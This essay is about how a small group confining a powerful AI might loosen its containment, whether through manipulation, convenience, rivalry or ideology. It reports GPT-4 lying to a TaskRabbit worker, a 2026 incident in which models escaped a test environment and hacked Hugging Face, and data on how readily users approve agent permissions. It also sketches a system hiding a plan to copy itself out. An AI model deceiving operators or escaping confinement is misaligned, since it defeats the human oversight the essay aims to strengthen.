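People often cite an older episode as the first time an AI manipulated a human to get past a barrier. In 2023 OpenAI described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, in which GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

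GPT-4 came up with the lie, but a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit. A researcher also carried out the model's actions because it couldn't use a web browser. The worker wasn't guarding anything and was paid to solve the puzzle. The episode shows that a 2023 model could produce a convenient lie in a situation that people had set up for it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a model would manipulate people, in favour of behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else. The July 2026 incident, unlike the CAPTCHA episode, meets that standard, since AISI was measuring hacking ability and didn't expect the model to approach strangers.

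### How closely the cases resemble the five

| Case | Who could act | Length of contact | Missing check | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton prison | A civilian supervisor and an officer | More than a year | Bag searches and honest night counts | An officer, after the escape |
| XZ Utils | One overworked volunteer | More than two years | Independent review of releases | An engineer outside the project |
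| Mark Kennedy | Campaigners who took him for a friend | About seven years | Any check on a member's background | His partner |
| The July 2026 test | The maintainer of an unrelated project | Four days at most | Live monitoring of the test | The maintainer, a member of the public and AISI's security team |

The first three rows are on record largely because they are failures. Investigators don't write 150-page reports about prison officers who ignore a prisoner's flattery for 20 years. Thousands of volunteers maintain software alone, and nobody knows how many have turned away somebody like Jia Tan. These cases can therefore show how guardianship by a few people fails, but not how often. The maintainer's refusal in 2026 is an exception, and we know about it mainly because AISI went back through the records of its own tests.

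Time may explain the difference between Collin and that maintainer. Jia Tan helped for years before he did any damage, while Mythos 5 arrived as a stranger and sought approval within days. Two cases can't establish that patience was the cause, especially since Collin was already struggling when the accounts pressured him. But the system the five are guarding has had, or soon will have had, as much time as Jia Tan to make itself useful.

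Human manipulators also had advantages that an AI lacks. Matt and Sweat needed company, affection and small comforts, as the people guarding them did, and could offer all of these face to face. Kennedy could share a house with the people he deceived. A confined AI has no body, and it can't pose as several people to operators who know there is only one system. Of the tactics used in the July 2026 incident, false identities would therefore be among the least useful against the five.

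On the other hand, every guard knows that prisoners want to leave, and guards can be trained for the usual approaches. The five don't know what their system would do with more reach, or whether it wants more. It may also be able to do the work they have given their lives to, which no prisoner could offer a guard.

The cases also differ in how long other people had to notice. Sweat needed 85 nights, and the XZ back door was public for 34 days before Freund raised the alarm. Each day gave a careful person another chance to prevent the worst outcome. A capable system might need only minutes if one of the five connects the network cable at two in the morning, when nobody else is awake.

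Unlike a prison governor, the five can save a copy of their system, return it to an earlier moment and see how it behaves when they change what it knows, much as AISI's researchers did. They could do this in their own building, without recruiting anyone or giving up secrecy. A clean result would prove little, because a system that suspected a test might behave well throughout. An attempt to deceive them in one of the replays would be much more informative, but useful only if they were prepared to act on it.

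## Whether the group would loosen confinement without being manipulated

The five might loosen their system's confinement for any of several reasons without being manipulated. Confinement makes the system less useful, rivals or the police may leave them short of time, and their ideology may favour release or treat mass harm as acceptable. Even if they replayed the system's past conversations for a year and never caught it deceiving them, they might still connect it to the internet the next month because they want what it could do with a connection.

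### The cost of security

Babcock and colleagues' 2017 guidelines distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, a division that reflects a trade-off between security and usability. The guidelines describe what each level has to achieve and which developers would tolerate it.

| Level | Standard | Examples | Who would probably accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Simple and convenient | Firewalls, software sandboxes | Developers who don't expect a breakthrough |
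| Medium | Costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Specialised hardware, constant outside supervision | Responsible developers who know their AI may reach human level |
| Heavy | Strong theoretical reasons to think even a superintelligence couldn't get round it | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Hardly anyone in a race |

The level of confinement that people tolerate most easily is also the least secure. Every major sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues examined had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years.

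They also warn that if containment is usable only up to a point, a researcher who reaches that point may break something essential to security in order to carry on. This is most likely when tools don't work inside the container or settings are annoying to configure. Developers may also switch off an alarm that seems to keep raising false alerts. All of this could happen without the AI communicating with the people involved.

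The burden can also grow while the rules stay the same. Gwern Branwen (2016) applies Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Under this law, as people speed up one part of a process, the slowest remaining part takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a task takes the group's system nine hours, plus one hour for an operator to carry files and run programs because the system has no network cable. If a better version does its share ten times faster, the whole task takes 1.9 hours, and the operator's share of the time rises from 10% to 53%.

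Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, responds to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave every action to people. He argues that "agent AIs", which act for themselves, will be more useful because nobody has to carry out their advice. He also expects them to become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. He accepts that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the move from tool AIs to agent AIs, but he thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

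The market has moved in the direction he predicted. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked 177,436 public tools that connect AI agents to other software. Tools that let an agent change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, and about 90% of those were for software work, so the figures are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

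### How readily people grant access

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure is weak evidence by itself. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic also included a request to run a plainly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

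Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers' own work was not at risk. But nobody had to persuade them to approve the command. If the five became equally careless, and each independently caught 5% of bad requests, a two-person rule would catch only about 10%.

People also grant more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have been replacing approvals with interruptions. Relying on interruptions is reasonable when people can undo the agent's mistakes, but it would be a poor safeguard against a system that could copy itself elsewhere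 before anyone interrupted.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action separately approved 40% of those seven. Only 35% of these participants let the assistant read private messages, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which was equally outside its instructions. The call looked helpful, and a request for newer data or a software update would look helpful to the five operators too.

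People seem to grant too much access more often than too little. In the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 97% of participants granted more access than was appropriate on at least one occasion.

### Rivals and the police

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can make teams careless even when all of them want to avoid a disaster. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team whose ability minus safety level is highest finishes first. Its safety level, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

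The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad to them as a disaster. When nobody knows how able any team is, each of the *n* teams settles on a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

If μ and the enmity *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces the two-team risk to zero. Doubling it would raise that risk to 75%, but the paper doesn't cover enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

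These numbers come from assumptions, and nobody has measured the enmity of a real AI team. But a group whose members have built their lives around a cause may well have high enmity. If Byrnes is right that many small actors could build such a system, the five could also have many rivals.

Their isolation may help a little. In the model, the two-team risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's ability, because a team with a close rival has more reason to cut corners. The five know very little about anyone else's progress, so they may feel less rushed, at least until they hear a rumour.

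The threat of a police raid would create more sudden urgency. If the five expected a raid the next day, they could no longer keep the system as it was. They could delete it, let the police seize it, or copy it to a computer somewhere else. Copying it might feel like rescuing their work, but it could give the system far more reach. The five could decide what they would do now, before any raid is expected.

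### Ideologies that favour release

Babcock and colleagues warn that an employee might deliberately release an AI for ideological reasons, and they cite two writers who took such ideas seriously. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines despite the danger to humanity and people determined to stop them. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher, argued that humans should build machines better than themselves and then give way to them.

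A group that agreed with Dietrich would have little reason to confine its AI for long. The five distrust theirs, so the danger is that one of them secretly favours release or comes to favour it. If one person in 50 favoured release, a random group of five would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such person. But the five chose one another for their beliefs, so the chance could be much lower, or close to certainty if their cause attracts people who favour release.

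A group that accepts mass harm, as Aum Shinrikyo did, might still confine an AI, because a weapon that chooses its own targets could attack the group or ruin its plans. But the group would lack one of the best reasons for caution, concern for everyone else. If it expected to lose, it might release the AI as a last act, and training its members to recognise manipulation would not prevent that.

### Fear as a reason for restraint

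Unlike the people in the permission studies, the five have good reason to fear the AI they work with. They also have no customers or investors to satisfy. If they believe that an unconfined system could kill them and everyone they care about, saving a few hours a week is a poor reason to loosen its confinement.

OpenAI's response to a breach in July 2026 gives this argument some support. Its models escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No operator had loosened the models' confinement. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) reports that the company deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI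 also paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after that.

The restraint had limits. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition for international help in slowing down. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

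The five don't face the commercial part of that pressure, so they may find it easier to stop. But OpenAI slowed down after its models had done something alarming, and a system that behaves well for a year doesn't alarm its operators. Fear is therefore probably more likely to stop the five from fully releasing the system than from granting it a small permission that seems almost harmless.

### Five pieces of honest advice

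Suppose the five believe that a famine is coming and that governments are ignoring it. They ask their system to forecast harvests so that farmers can prepare. Over a year, it gives them the following advice, all of it true.

| Month | The system's advice | What the five grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The forecasts are poor because the weather data are a year old | New data on a drive every week |
| 3 | Copying the data takes an operator six hours a week | A connection that can only download |
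| 5 | The system repeats old work every morning because it keeps no notes | Permanent memory |
| 8 | It could improve the forecasts by testing programs on more computers | An account on a rented server |
| 12 | Farmers get warnings a day late because an operator has to send them | Permission to send the warnings itself |

The five check each claim and find it correct. When they ask about the risks of a permission, the system answers as truthfully and fully as it can. The forecasts improve, and some farmers probably avoid ruin because of them.

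By the end of the year, the system can read material from the internet, remember what it learns, run programs on somebody else's computer and send messages to strangers. The five operators have never discussed whether to release it. They considered each permission separately, but five permissions form ten pairs, and a pair can be much riskier than either permission alone. For example, permanent memory is far riskier once the system has a server on which to carry out a long plan.

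The system could advise its operators to loosen its confinement without any desire for freedom. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an AI asked for the best plan to achieve almost any goal would recommend giving itself the power to act, because it is the most capable resource its owners have. He acknowledged in the discussion that he had a toy example in mind, and that how far it applies to real systems was a much longer question. A commenter asked how to stop people from giving an AI this power gradually when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

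### When advice becomes manipulation

In the harvest example, the system persuaded the five without manipulating them, but it still gained much of what manipulation could have won.

A small change to the story would make it manipulation. Suppose that by month 5 the system had worked out that memory and a server would let it copy itself out of the building, and that it planned to do so. Its remark about repeating old work would still be true, but it would be deceiving the five by hiding its plan, which is what they most needed to know.

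Other omissions are harder to classify. Branwen cites Armstrong's point that an AI's summary may leave out an important downside or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. Every summary leaves something out, so an omission isn't manipulation merely because it turns out to matter. A reasonable test is whether the five would still have agreed if the system had told them everything relevant it knew, including where it expected the permissions to lead. If they would have refused, and the system withheld information for that reason, it manipulated them.

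The system might also mislead them without planning to. If the five keep retraining it on the advice they liked best, and they tend to like advice that plays down risks, it could learn to leave risks out without aiming for more access. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether deception requires intent, but either way the five would be deciding with incomplete information.

The five can't apply the test themselves because they don't know everything the system knows. A year of conversations could be identical whether the system was honest or deceptive.

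The group can still protect itself without knowing which kind of year it has had, provided it doesn't rely on spotting lies. Suppose the group has a 30% chance of loosening the containment too far for its own reasons and an independent 10% chance of doing so because of manipulation. Training that made manipulation impossible would reduce the total risk only from 37% to 30%, because even an operator who is excellent at detecting deception would find none in the harvest example.

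A limit on what the system may have works whatever the operators' reasons for loosening it, but only if it settles the decision beforehand. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% among people who set no rules and decided every time. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain. But a rule to ask later leaves the decision until the moment when the permission looks most useful.

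The five might also judge better if they considered the permissions together. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In the harvest example, the five could have asked the system in month 1 to list every permission it expected to need that year, and decided then which ones never to grant.
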